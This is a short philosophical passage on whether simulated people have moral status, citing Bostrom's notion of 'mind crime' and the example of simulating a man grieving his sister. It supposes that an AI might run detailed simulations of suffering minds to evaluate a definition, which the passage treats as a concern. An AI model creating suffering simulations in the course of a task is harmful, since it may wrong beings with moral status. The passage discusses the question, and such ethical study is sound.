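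If simulated people can suffer, they may have moral status, meaning that their treatment matters for their own sake. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". Simulating hunger would then mean making someone hungry. A definition that nobody runs harms no one, but an AI might run detailed simulations to estimate what the definition would return. A designer who wants realistic reactions to grief, for example, would want the man's simulated sister to die and the man to mourn her. A more faithful simulation of his grief gives us more reason to think that someone is actually grieving.
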